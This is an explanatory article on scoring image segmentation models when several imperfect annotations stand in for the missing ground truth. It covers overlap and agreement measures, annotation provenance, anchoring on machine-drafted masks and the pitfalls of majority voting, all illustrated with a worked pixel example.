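# Scoring segmentation models against several imperfect annotations

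## Scoring a segmentation when no annotation is known to be right

Image segmentation means deciding which pixels of an image belong to an object. Radiologists do it when they trace a tumour on a scan, and mapmakers do it when they outline floodwater on a satellite photograph. Computer models now do both. Segmentation produces a mask, the set of pixels marked as the object. In a 3D scan, the mask consists of voxels, the small cubes that take the place of pixels.

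Researchers normally score a segmentation model by comparing its predicted masks for a set of test images with reference masks drawn by an expert. Most papers call the reference masks the "ground truth", which assumes that the expert was right. Often nobody can confirm that, or no expert masks exist, and the researchers have only a few imperfect masks from crowd workers, disagreeing specialists, older software or other models. An annotation source is whoever or whatever produced one set of these masks.

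In a hypothetical image with pixels numbered 1 to 100, the object occupies pixels 1 to 20 and a shadow falls on pixels 21 to 24. Annotation sources A and B both mistake the shadow for part of the object and mark pixels 1 to 24. Source C misses the object's last two pixels and marks 1 to 18. Model X predicts 1 to 20, which is exactly right, and model Y predicts 1 to 24, which includes the shadow.

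| | Pixels marked | Dice against the truth | IoU against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 1–24 | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| Source B | 1–24 | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| Source C | 1–18 | 0.947 | 0.900 |
| Model X | 1–20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model Y | 1–24 | 0.909 | 0.833 |

### Dice and IoU

The Dice score is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their sizes. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. Model Y's mask has 24 pixels, the true object has 20, and they overlap on 20, so Y scores 2 × 20 / (24 + 20) = 0.909. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap by the number of pixels in at least one of the masks. For Y that is 20 / 24 = 0.833.

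The two scores carry the same information about a single pair of masks, because Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). They therefore always rank predictions on one image in the same order, though their averages over many images can rank models differently. Both are used because they leave out the background that neither mask marks. If the score were the share of pixels with the correct label, Y would get 0.96 and a model that marked nothing would get 0.80. The same error lowers Dice more on a small object than on a large one. Four surplus pixels lower Y's Dice by 0.09 on an object of 20 pixels, but would lower it by 0.01 on an object of 200. Since neither score measures how far an outline strays, researchers often add a distance measure, as *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) does with the Hausdorff distance, which is roughly the largest gap between the two masks.

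X scores 1.0 against the truth and Y scores 0.909. In practice, people scoring X and Y see only A, B and C.

### Why the expert mask is missing

According to *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), most segmentation datasets lack verified clean masks. Part of the reason is the time labelling takes. For photographs of sliced brain tissue, *Automated Segmentation of Coronal Brain Tissue Slabs for 3D Neuropathology* (2025) reports an average of 3 minutes 29 seconds per slab, or about 215 hours of continuous work for 1,414 photographs. Three-dimensional anatomy takes far longer. For *SIAM*, a model that segments the whole head in MRI scans, Valabregue, Khemir and colleagues (2026) spent several weeks labelling each of five subjects. Having several experts label every test image multiplies the work.

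Spending more on annotation doesn't help when the image lacks the information. Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026), in *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, had 104 volunteers outline objects in five underwater scenes, each photographed in clear, cloudier and very cloudy water. In the cloudiest images, the volunteers outlined only a few conspicuous objects precisely and consistently missed things in the upper half of the picture, farther from the camera. The researchers knew what was missed because they had masks of the same objects from clear water, but most people with a murky photograph have no clear one for comparison. Flood mapping has the same problem. Randall and Heisenberg (2026), in *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels*, show maps from the Copernicus Emergency Management Service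 whose annotators left cloud-covered ground unmarked although there was water under the cloud.

Some objects have no definite edge. Bruises fade into the surrounding skin, so *BruNet* (2026) calls a single precise contour "often clinically unrealistic". *MARC* (2026) notes that the boundaries of cells in tissue can also be biologically ambiguous. In other cases the object is clearly visible but its name is ambiguous. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), which presents Meta's model for segmenting whatever a short phrase names, gives the example of whether "mirror" includes the frame. An instruction to annotators could resolve that ambiguity, but not the blurred edge of a bruise.

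### Slips, habits and ambiguity

When several sources mark the same image differently, only some of the differences are mistakes, so the reason for each difference matters for scoring. *A small note on variation in segmentation annotations* (Ørting, 2020) sorts the differences into plain errors, such as a stray click or the wrong structure; differing interpretations of the task, such as whether a brain tumour includes the swelling around it; and the inherent ambiguity of a poor signal. Ørting would eliminate the errors, exploit the interpretations and treat the ambiguity as a measure of uncertainty about the true mask. For scoring, it helps to split the mistakes further into random slips and habitual errors.

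Annotators' slips push the boundary outward in some places and inward in others, and different annotators slip in different places, so these errors average out over enough masks. Habits don't average out within one annotator's work, because they push the boundary the same way on every image. He (2026), in *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?*, describes the variability between medical annotators as a mixture of slips and habits, with a rater who consistently draws too wide as the standard example of a habit. The skin-lesion and cell-microscopy datasets in *That Label's Got Style* (2023) also show this bias, as their better masks follow the object closely and their poorer ones generally include too much.

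*Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias and variance of individual annotators. Three researchers each outlined the prostate in 6,644 ultrasound images. The model gives every pixel a score that depends only on the image, then adds a constant bias for each annotator and random variation around that bias. A positive bias makes an annotator more likely to mark any pixel, which widens the outline. For annotators 1, 2 and 3, the estimated biases were 0.265, −1.042 and 0.772, with variances of 0.208, 0.946 and 0.738. Annotator 2 draws tight outlines, annotator 3 draws wide ones, and both are much less consistent than annotator 1.

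The biases describe how the three annotators differ from one another, because the training procedure penalises the model when the biases don't sum to zero (they sum to −0.005). If all three annotators drew too wide by the same amount, the biases would barely reflect it. The neutral point was a clinician's higher-quality mask, but this may not remove a shared error, because the clinician made the mask by correcting the majority vote of the same three researchers.

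Unlike an error, which is a departure from the true mask, ambiguity means that the image or the definition of the object leaves more than one mask defensible, so two annotators can disagree without either being wrong. Error and ambiguity are not always easy to tell apart. Among the 79 volunteers who annotated clear images in the underwater study, 12 outlined the LEGO baseboard on which the scene stood. The reference masks leave the baseboard out, so outlining it counts against these volunteers, though Humblot-Renaux and colleagues concede that marking it was arguably reasonable. One volunteer outlined only the largest rock, which is harder to defend.

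A single mask rarely shows why a source marked the pixels it did. Source C left out pixels 19 and 20, which might be a slip, but C might also always draw tight, or the edge might be blurred there. Masks of many images from the same source would show a habit, and a written definition of the object would remove some of the ambiguity. In the invented example, the object is defined to end at pixel 20, so including the shadow is an error.

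### Independent and shared errors

Two sources make independent errors if, given the true mask, their errors coincide no more often than expected by chance. They make a shared error when the same mistake appears in both more often than that. The definition conditions on the true mask because good annotators agree on most pixels by being right, and that agreement is harmless.

Annotations A and B each wrongly mark 4 of the 80 background pixels, a rate of 5%. If their errors were independent, they would coincide by chance on about 80 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.2 pixels, but they coincide on all 4. The shadow caused this error in both annotations and in model Y's output, so Y shares an error with two of the three annotations available to score it.

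Errors in the reference make a good model look worse than it is when they are independent of the model's own errors, but errors that a model shares with the reference make it look better and can put the worse model first. Randall and Heisenberg cite a calculation by Lam and Stork for classifiers, programs that give each case a single label. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that is wrong on 6% of cases will appear to have an error rate about 15% higher than its true rate. With two classes and independent errors, the classifier disagrees with the label when only the classifier is wrong (0.06 × 0.99) or only the label is wrong (0.94 × 0.01), which gives an apparent error rate of 6.9%. If every wrong label instead falls on a case that the classifier also gets wrong, the two agree on that 1% and the apparent error rate drops to 5%.

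Methods for handling several annotations rely heavily on independence, which has been called the central modelling assumption of the standard approach. In *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images*, Zhang, Tanno and colleagues (2020) assume it both between annotators and between pixels. This seems a strong assumption for people looking at the same picture, since a pixel that is hard for one of them is usually hard for the others. The volunteers who annotated the cloudy underwater images worked separately and still missed the same objects.

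Assuming that annotators and models make independent errors is a stronger assumption in 2026, when models produce or draft so many of the masks. Drafts save time. In an industrial microscopy project, *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026) reports that starting from a model's draft cut annotation time by 78% on average. *Enhancing efficiency in paediatric brain tumour segmentation* (2025) reports that the median time for one type of tumour region fell from 48 minutes to 8. But people who correct a draft tend to leave some of it unchanged. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared annotators who saw a proposed class for an object with annotators who saw none, and found that those who saw a proposal accepted it too readily. In a video-labelling experiment, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found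 that annotators revised a model's suggestions by moving boundaries, relabelling, splitting and merging, but never deleted one outright. Neither experiment involved masks, so applying these findings to segmentation is an analogy, though a reasonable one. Two annotators who correct the same draft can both keep its mistakes, and a model with similar training may well make them too.

Common training data has the same effect without any human in between. FreeSurfer, a long-established program for brain MRI, systematically includes part of the claustrum, a neighbouring structure, when it outlines the putamen, and Valabregue and colleagues point out that models trained on FreeSurfer's masks reproduce the mistake. *In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025) compared six CT segmentation models on scans that had no expert masks. Five of the six had trained on the same public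 dataset, one of them on a refined version of its labels, so the six models' masks were not independent.

Meta's pipeline for SAM 3 produced 52 million masks with some human involvement and another 1.4 billion with none. Part of the benchmark that accompanies the model uses reference masks that its predecessor, SAM 2, generated from boxes. The origin of a reference can change a model's score considerably. In *Feasibility of Indoor Frame-Wise Lidar Semantic Segmentation*, Wu, Gonzales Torres and colleagues (2026) trained a model for indoor laser scans on labels that another model had produced. Its mean IoU over classes was up to 56% against labels of that kind and about 36% against manual ones. The manual labels cover 1,720 frames from a single building, so some of the gap may be due to the choice of scans, but errors that the trained model shares with the generated labels are the likely explanation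 for the rest.

Human masks can also be worse than the predictions they are used to grade. *Contrastive Mask Fidelity* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic judge to compare human and model masks in ten collections of aerial and satellite images. For man-made classes such as buildings, roads and cars, the judge preferred the model's mask in 62–85% of cases. The judge is itself a model, and it matched the majority of three experts on 81% of a set of disputed pairs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

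### Combining the annotations or keeping them apart

There are two ways to score a prediction against several imperfect masks when none is trusted. The first is to combine the masks into a single consensus reference and score every prediction against that. *IMA++* (2025), a dataset of 14,967 skin-lesion images, has two to five masks for 2,394 of them. It combines these both by majority voting, which keeps the pixels that most sources marked, and by STAPLE, an algorithm that estimates the true mask and each source's reliability together. The second is to score each prediction against every mask separately. Carion and colleagues do this on the part of their benchmark where three annotators labelled each image, and keep the best of the three scores.

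Whether to combine the annotations depends on what one believes about why they disagree. Combining makes sense if there is one true mask and each source gives a noisy version of it. Zhang and colleagues defend that view by arguing that a physical object has only one true boundary, and they contrast it with methods that treat every expert's mask as a realistic instance of the truth. Their argument is persuasive for a prostate or a rock but much less so for a bruise, where a consensus may be an outline that no annotator would have drawn.

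Neither route removes a shared error by itself. If nearly all the annotators miss an object, combining their masks will not restore it, and scoring against each mask in turn will penalise a model for finding it. In the invented example, the majority is wrong, since A and B include the shadow and only C leaves it out. The test of any scoring procedure is whether it can still rank X above Y using only A, B and C.

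## Checking how the annotations were made and how far they agree

Annotation sources A and B mark exactly the same 24 pixels, including the shadow. They may have made this mistake independently, or both may have started from a file that already contained it. The masks look the same either way, so it is worth recording how each annotation was made before computing any score.

### The provenance table

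A provenance table has a row for each annotation source and each model under test, to show any links between sources or between a source and a model. Its columns record who drew the masks, what instructions they had, what software they used, what mask was already on the screen when they began, and what data trained any model involved. In the invented example, suppose that P is an older segmentation program and that the table looks like this.

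| | Who drew the mask | Instructions | Software | Starting mask | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | Crowd worker | "Outline the object" | Web tool with a brush | Draft by P | For P: an old public dataset |
| Source B | Another crowd worker | "Outline the object" | Web tool with a brush | Draft by P | For P: an old public dataset |
| Source C | Specialist | Two pages with pictures | Hospital workstation | None | None |
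| Model X | Model | None | – | None | Masks that specialists drew by hand |
| Model Y | Model | None | – | None | Masks that P produced |

Wherever two rows have the same entry in a column, the same error can affect both. Different people made A and B, but the rest of their entries match. Most likely P included the shadow and both people left it in, and Y, which was trained on P's masks, learned the same mistake. The table doesn't prove this, but running P on the image would settle it.

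In practice, these tables have gaps. In the flood maps that Randall and Heisenberg examined, the metadata did not record that clouds had hidden part of the ground, and the dataset did not include the satellite images the annotators had used. For a 2023 flood in Italy, an automated process had produced some of the labels because images were missing. Randall and Heisenberg obtained the original images for their examples, but they describe that as uncommon. When a cell can't be filled in, the cautious assumption is that the missing entry matches another annotation's.

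### The annotators and their instructions

Annotators with the same background can have the same habits. Li, Aldridge and colleagues, in *Estimating the Ground Truth from Multiple Individual Segmentations Incorporating Prior Pattern Analysis*, had eight dermatologists from one Edinburgh department outline 50 skin lesions on the same kind of pen tablet. They measured how ragged each outline was and found that each dermatologist kept to one of two styles for all 50 lesions, drawing either detailed outlines that follow the edge or compact ones that enclose the general region. A bigger problem for scoring is that all eight either traced the lesion exactly or went outside it, so averaging their masks gives an outline that is too wide, and recruiting more colleagues who draw the same way would not fix it.

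Instructions can change such habits. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest experiment on labelling instructions in medical imaging, in which 864 people outlined surgical instruments in frames from keyhole-surgery videos. Of these, 708 were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 156 worked for four professional labelling companies. Each annotator received one of three sets of instructions: 168 words of text, 446 words that added counterexamples and uncommon cases, or 961 words with pictures. For each set, four people from each of the five providers (Mechanical Turk and the four companies) annotated each of the 234 frames, producing 14,040 annotated images. The researchers scored these against high-quality reference masks.

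The longer text made no measurable difference. The median Dice score stayed the same, and the number of severe errors, where the annotation of an instrument scored a Dice of 0, rose by a median of 0.4% across the providers. Adding pictures to the longer text cut severe errors by a median of 33.9%, with reductions of 13.6% to 52.3% across the providers. The odds of a severe error with text and pictures were 0.37 times the odds with the shortest text. The gain came mainly from difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. Once an annotator had found an instrument, the pictures did not significantly improve the outline.

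Annotation quality depended more on who did the work than on the instructions. With the shortest text instructions, the companies' annotators reached a median Dice of 0.93 and the Mechanical Turk workers 0.67. Adding pictures raised the median by 20% for the Mechanical Turk workers but by only 1.7% for the companies' annotators. The two groups used different annotation software, which may explain part of the gap, and the experiment covers a single dataset.

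When all annotators get the same instructions, they all lack guidance on whatever the instructions leave out. The shortest instructions, for example, did not mention captions overlaid on the video, so annotators had to guess how to treat them. In the invented example, "Outline the object" gives A and B no reason to delete the shadow. Published material often lacks the information needed to fill in this column. Rädsch and colleagues found that 76% of recent competitions registered with MICCAI, the largest society for medical image computing, reported no labelling instructions, although the society's guideline asks for them.

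### The software and the image on the screen

The settings of annotation software can affect the masks. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026) asked three senior retina specialists to mark four kinds of diabetic damage in 51 photographs of the back of the eye. The software's brush had a default diameter of 10 pixels. Although the specialists could shrink it, two of them effectively never did, and many lesions were marked at exactly that size. Contrast enhancement made one specialist much more sensitive to haemorrhages, and that specialist marked four times as many per image as either colleague.

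Annotators who have no tool in common can still make the same error because of a flaw in the image. In interviews afterwards, the researchers learned that several of the "microaneurysms" (tiny bulges in blood vessels) marked by two of the specialists were dust on the camera lens. The specks appeared at identical coordinates in different patients' photographs, and the researchers found 1,767 of them in 638 images from the same collection. A model could easily make the same mistake. Where images come from several machines, a sixth column for the camera or scanner would be useful.

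### The training data

Models can also score higher because of mistakes they learned from FreeSurfer's masks. Valabregue and colleagues noticed that one such model, FastSurfer, scored unusually well on grey matter in two brain MRI datasets, and they attributed this to FreeSurfer's systematic error. Their own model got lower Dice scores there, although they judged its segmentation better, particularly at the boundary with the white matter. They were interpreting results for a model they developed, but their explanation fits how the annotations were made.

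*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) measured this effect with labels instead of masks. In the experiment, 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, both alone and with the help of a classifier trained on labels from the same public repository that supplied the reference labels. Against those labels, the classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, but a student who followed the classifier into one of the repository's mistakes was marked correct. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing the repository's labels, and put 23 of the 50 in the doubtful middle grade. On the other 27, the gain was from 78.4% to 80.8% and no longer statistically significant. It isn't clear that the panel's grades are better than the repository's labels, because its members often disagreed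 and 27 images are few.

The table should also record where the test images came from and who selected them. Giebeler and colleagues compared six CT models, most of which share training data. One had also trained on 7,172 scans from the collection that supplied the test scans, and the lead developer of another had selected the sample.

### Measuring agreement

With the table filled in, the next step is to measure how closely the sources agree. Pairwise Dice is the ordinary Dice score with two sources in place of a prediction and a reference:

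Dice(A, C) = 2 × |A ∩ C| / (|A| + |C|)

Here |A| is the number of pixels that A marks, and |A ∩ C| is the number that both A and C mark. A and C share 18 pixels, so their Dice is 36 / (24 + 18) = 0.857. The Dice for A and B is 1.0. k sources form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and researchers usually report the average Dice over these pairs.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sources agree beyond what chance would produce:

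κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is the share of pixels to which both sources give the same label. The expected agreement p_e is the share on which they would agree if each marked pixels at random at its own overall rate. Of the 100 pixels, 18 are marked by both A and C and 76 by neither, so p_o is 0.94. A marks 24% of the image and C marks 18%, so p_e is 0.24 × 0.18 + 0.76 × 0.82 = 0.666. Kappa is then (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.274 / 0.334 = 0.82.

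Unlike Dice, kappa depends on how much empty background the image contains. Cropping the image to its first 30 pixels would lower kappa for A and C to 0.55. In an image of 1,000 pixels it would be 0.85, and with still more background it would approach the Dice score of 0.857. Kappas from images with very different amounts of background are therefore not comparable.

A single average can also mix different kinds of disagreement. The three retina specialists had a mean IoU of only 0.16, partly because they often marked different lesions. 38% of all the lesions were marked by only one of them. For lesions that at least two specialists had found, the IoU rose to 0.47. Some of the remaining disagreement was about names. Specialists often agreed that a small red lesion was there, but one called it a microaneurysm and another a haemorrhage. To separate finding a lesion from outlining it, Lepetit-Aimon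 and colleagues counted lesions instead of pixels. A specialist's precision is the share of their lesions that at least one colleague also marked, and their recall is the share of the colleagues' lesions that they marked too. The most thorough specialist had the lowest precision and the highest recall. Without a true mask, we can't tell from these figures whether that specialist marked too much or the colleagues missed lesions.

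The last statistic is a source's agreement with itself when it annotates the same image twice:

Dice(A₁, A₂) = 2 × |A₁ ∩ A₂| / (|A₁| + |A₂|)

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two experienced oncologists outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand on CT scans of 15 patients, then did it again at least two weeks later. To keep them from recognising the repeats, the researchers told them there were 30 patients. For the prostate, one oncologist's two sets of outlines agreed at a Dice of 0.86 and the other's at 0.83. The two oncologists agreed with each other at 0.78.

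Repeat annotations by the same source reveal slips, because a slip rarely happens twice in the same place, but they don't reveal habits. Suppose source C annotates the invented image again. If it marks pixels 1 to 20, its self-agreement is 0.947 and it probably left out the last two pixels by mistake the first time. If it marks 1 to 18 again, C either has a habit of drawing tight outlines or really sees the edge there.

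### When agreement is too good

Self-agreement also helps detect annotations that were not made independently. Two people who work separately should not normally agree with each other more closely than each agrees with themselves. If crowd worker A redrew the image from scratch and reached a Dice of 0.95 with the earlier mask, the perfect score between A and B would be hard to explain as independent work. One exact match on a small, sharp object means little, but pixel-for-pixel identical outlines on many images are almost certainly a sign that one source copied the other or that both kept a common draft.

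Agreement also doesn't show which source is best. A and B each have an average Dice of 0.929 with the other two sources, while C has 0.857, so dropping the source with the lowest agreement would remove C, the most accurate of the three.

### Annotators who correct a machine's draft

Annotators very often start from the same machine-drafted mask, though they rarely copy each other's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, defines the anchoring effect as a systematic shift from a person's unaided judgement toward the machine's prediction. Three recent experiments on masks show how large this shift can be.

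The oncologists in Arjmandi's study drew contours by hand, and two months later they corrected contours that a commercial program had drafted for the same patients. In a second phase of the study by Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues, one of the senior specialists and two junior ones corrected a model's draft on 16 of the photographs. Ionescu, Ráduly and colleagues trained models to segment two air-filled spaces in the skull, the mastoid cells behind the ear and the sphenoid sinus behind the nose (*Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography*, 2026). Two experts corrected the models' masks, and on a smaller set of scans they drew masks from scratch without seeing the models' output.

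| | Drawn by hand | Corrected from a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | | |
| Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues, retinal lesions (IoU) | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Arjmandi and colleagues, prostate (Dice) | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Ionescu and colleagues, mastoid (Dice) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Ionescu and colleagues, sphenoid (Dice) | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Dice between annotators and the drafting model | | |
| Ionescu and colleagues, mastoid | 0.81 | 0.95–0.97 |
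| Ionescu and colleagues, sphenoid | 0.83–0.85 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Dice between annotators and an expert consensus | | |
| Arjmandi and colleagues, prostate (two oncologists) | 0.85 and 0.83 | 0.81 and 0.80 |

Agreement rose in every case. In the prostate study, the oncologists agreed with each other on the corrected drafts (0.89) more closely than either had agreed with themselves when drawing by hand (0.86 and 0.83), which is the suspicious pattern described above. On the retinal photographs, the annotators kept 448 drafted lesions and left the model's outlines of 444 unchanged. The change of annotators between the phases may account for some of the rise from 0.16 to 0.71, but the identical outlines come from the model's drafts.

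Agreement rose, but the prostate contours became less accurate. Arjmandi and colleagues had a panel of three clinicians draw a consensus contour, and the program's prostate drafts reached a Dice of 0.74 against it. The oncologists' corrections improved the drafts, but the results were still worse than the contours the same oncologists drew by hand. The corrected contours' Dice was about a third of the way from the hand-drawn score down to the draft score. By hand, the oncologists tended to draw the middle of the prostate too large, whereas the corrected drafts were systematically too small there. For the bladder and the hip joints, which have clear edges, correcting a draft worked about as well as drawing by hand or better. The researchers suggest that the oncologists may have deliberately accepted contours that were good enough for treatment. That would be reasonable in a clinic, but the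 reference would still contain the error.

In Ionescu's study, the same mastoid model scores 0.95–0.97 against corrected copies of its own masks and 0.81 against masks that the experts drew without seeing the model's. The first comparison covers 28 sides of the head and the second covers 8, so the gap is approximate. Ionescu and colleagues first used the corrected masks for validation. During revision they reclassified those results as a description of the workflow and made the blind masks the primary test, which seems right.

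The shift was smaller in ordinary clinical work. According to *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, clinicians' final contours for rectal cancer patients became more similar to an automatic contouring program's unedited output once the program was in use. The Dice score between them rose from 0.80 to 0.88 for the surrounding organs but only from 0.87 to 0.88 for the treatment target. These figures compare different groups of patients before and after the program was introduced.

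Most studies of drafts have not tested for anchoring. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies in which clinicians edited automatic contours. Nearly all found better agreement than with manual contours, but only Arjmandi's explicitly assessed bias toward the machine. Some of the gains are hard to explain by clinicians seeing the anatomy better. For the left brachial plexus, a bundle of nerves running from the neck to the arm, one study reported a Dice of 0.33 for manual contours and 0.89 for edited drafts.

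But drafts don't always have this effect. The annotators of the retinal lesions removed 13 of the 14 cotton-wool spots (pale, fluffy patches) that the model had drafted, because it was bad at them. The senior specialist who had marked the most haemorrhages by hand added 20 that the draft lacked. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who checked machine-filled tables had only a weak tendency to leave errors in place to save work. Those with a more negative attitude to AI corrected more and were more accurate. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* found that the bias toward a proposed class varied with how ambiguous the object looked.

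The clearest negative result comes from text. In *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists corrected data fields that a language model had extracted from reports, and then filled in the fields for 196 of the cases again without the model's draft. Kappa between them hardly changed: the median difference was zero, and 72 of 93 comparisons were identical. Picking a category from a report leaves less room for drift than placing an edge on a blurred image, so this is weak evidence about masks. The design is well worth copying, however. A project that used drafts can have its annotators redo a random sample from a blank image and compute, for each person:

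anchoring = Dice(corrected mask, draft) − Dice(blank-start mask, draft)

If A redrew the invented image from scratch and marked pixels 1 to 20, the Dice with P's draft would fall from 1.0 to 0.909, an anchoring effect of 0.09. The people who redo the sample should not have seen the drafts of those images recently, and ideally never. This check is needed even when annotators edit the drafts heavily. In the video-labelling experiment in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, annotators accepted only 24.2% of the machine's segments unchanged, but they may still have edited around its structure.

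### A tested model that votes on its own reference

The provenance table may show that a model under test is also one of the annotation sources. This can easily happen when human masks are scarce and someone fills the panel with model output. Suppose there are only two human masks, A and C, and a majority vote among A, C and a third voter decides each pixel.

| Voters | Reference | Dice of X | Dice of Y |
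|---|---|---|---|
| A, C and Y | 1–24 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| A, C and X | 1–20 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

A and C disagree on pixels 19 to 24, so whichever model is the third voter decides all six and gets a perfect score. In any panel of three, the model's vote decides the reference wherever the other two voters disagree, so the model can lose points only where both of them contradict it. The contest is still unfair if both models vote. With A, B, C, X and Y voting, the shadow gets three votes out of five and Y scores 1.0 again.

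Requiring unanimity has a different flaw. To find problem cases among their six CT models, Giebeler and colleagues took as consensus the part of each structure that all six had marked, and computed each model's Dice with it. Such a consensus lies inside every model's mask. If R is the consensus and M is a model's mask, the overlap is always R itself, so

Dice = 2 × |R| / (|R| + |M|)

and the score depends only on the size of the model's mask. The smallest mask always wins. A model that cut off half of a vertebra would shrink the consensus for all six and then come first. Giebeler and colleagues used the scores to pick out structures with less than 90% agreement for visual inspection, and for that purpose a low score is useful whichever model is at fault. As a ranking of the models it would be misleading.

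Leaving the tested model out of its own reference may not be enough, because the provenance table may show that other panel members have to be excluded too. A second model trained on the same data would cast much the same votes. So would a person who had corrected the tested model's draft, which is how the mastoid model came to score 0.97. In the invented example, Y learned from P, and P drafted the masks of A and B, so Y in effect has two votes without being on the panel.

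## Combining annotations by voting

In a majority vote, a pixel belongs to the consensus reference if more than half of the annotation sources marked it. If v of the K sources marked a pixel, the condition is

v / K > 1/2

The vote uses only the masks, counts every source equally and has no settings to tune. In *Morphologically-Aware Consensus Computation via Heuristics-based IterATive Optimization (MACCHIatO)*, Hamzaoui, Montagne and colleagues (2023) show that the result is the mask that differs from the sources' masks on the fewest pixels in total. They also point out that adding empty background around the object doesn't change the result.

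In the invented example, pixels 1 to 18 get three votes, pixels 19 to 24 get two (from A and B) and the rest get none, so the reference is pixels 1 to 24. Voting restores the two pixels that C missed, but it also keeps the shadow. As a result, model X, which is exactly right, gets a Dice score of 0.909 and wrongly ranks below model Y, which includes the shadow and scores 1.0.

### Choosing the threshold

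A vote can also ask for just one source, or for all of them.

| Votes needed | Reference | Dice of X | Dice of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 (any source) | 1–24 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| 2 of 3 (majority) | 1–24 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| 3 of 3 (all sources) | 1–18 | 0.947 | 0.857 |

Requiring all three annotations to agree puts X first, but only because the resulting reference is too small and so favours small masks. A model that marked pixels 1 to 17, missing three pixels of the object, would score 0.971 and beat X.

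The number of votes needed to label a pixel as object affects which errors remain in the reference. Suppose three sources each get 10% of pixels wrong, independently of one another. If one vote is enough, the reference wrongly includes 27.1% of the background (1 − 0.9³) and misses 0.1% of the object (0.1³). If a pixel needs all three votes, the two figures swap. A majority vote gets 2.8% of each wrong.

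Annotators' known tendency to err in one direction can justify a voting threshold other than half. Li and colleagues studied outlines by eight Edinburgh dermatologists, who either traced a lesion exactly or went outside it. If every mask contains the whole lesion, so does their intersection, which is at least as tight as the best single mask. A majority vote gives a wider mask. Li and colleagues simulated eight such masks, four detailed and four compact, and the majority vote came last of four methods, with an IoU of 0.962 against the true mask. Their own method, which favours the detailed masks, reached 0.978. The gap is small, and they built the pattern that their method exploits into the simulation.

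Without such knowledge, half is the natural threshold, because it treats a surplus pixel and a missed one as equally bad. Dice doesn't weigh them equally. *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels* proves that the mask with the best expected pixel accuracy and the mask with the best Dice both come from thresholding the probability that a pixel is labelled as object, but at different thresholds. If we compute Dice against the share of sources that marked each pixel, adding a pixel with share p to a mask adds 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises a score of D whenever p is greater than D/2. When the sources agree closely and the best possible Dice is 0.9, the cut-off is 0.45. When they agree so badly that the best possible Dice is 0.5, the cut-off is 0.25.

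### Ties and several classes

With an even number of sources, the vote is tied at some pixels. ITK, an open-source library for processing medical images, gives these pixels an "undecided" label, which by default is one higher than the largest label in the input masks. If the masks use 0 for background and 1 for object, undecided pixels get a 2. A script that treats every non-zero pixel as object will then turn a vote between two sources into the union of their masks, and the error may go unnoticed. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of vehicles in traffic-camera images, broke ties over vehicle type at random. That is harmless when labelling a whole vehicle, especially as fewer than 0.5% of cases were tied, but choosing at random for each pixel of a mask would fill the disputed area with speckles.

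With two sources, every disagreement is a tie. He explains that the masks alone can't show which source is right, because they are equally consistent with either. If only A and C were available in the invented example, counting ties as object would make the reference 1 to 24 and Y would score higher, while counting them as background would make it 1 to 18 and X would score higher.

Of the 2,394 images in *IMA++* that have several masks, 2,130 have exactly two, so any disagreement between them is a tie. In 23 images, the annotators' masks don't overlap at all. A vote between two of them then leaves no lesion if ties count as background and two if ties count as lesion. The mean Dice between the dataset's majority-vote masks and its STAPLE masks is only 0.86, and ties probably account for much of the difference. It is better to use an odd number of sources, at least three. Where that isn't possible,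 the tie rule should appear next to the scores.

When there are more than two classes, each pixel usually gets the label with the most votes, even if that is less than half of them. This can split the votes for a lesion between lesion types. Suppose seven specialists look at a red spot on a retina, and two call it a microaneurysm, two call it a haemorrhage and three mark nothing. Background wins with three votes, although four of the seven saw a lesion. Voting first on whether there is a lesion and then on its type avoids this. *BMD-45* similarly separates location from class by averaging the corners of the boxes that people drew around a vehicle and then taking a vote on the vehicle's type.

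### Shapes that no source drew

A pixelwise vote ignores neighbouring pixels, so the result can have ragged edges and isolated specks. It can also lose an object that every annotator found. If three people each trace a blood vessel one pixel wide, and their lines fall in neighbouring columns, no pixel gets two votes and the vessel disappears. Hamzaoui and colleagues give a similar example in which voting among three masks produces an empty mask.

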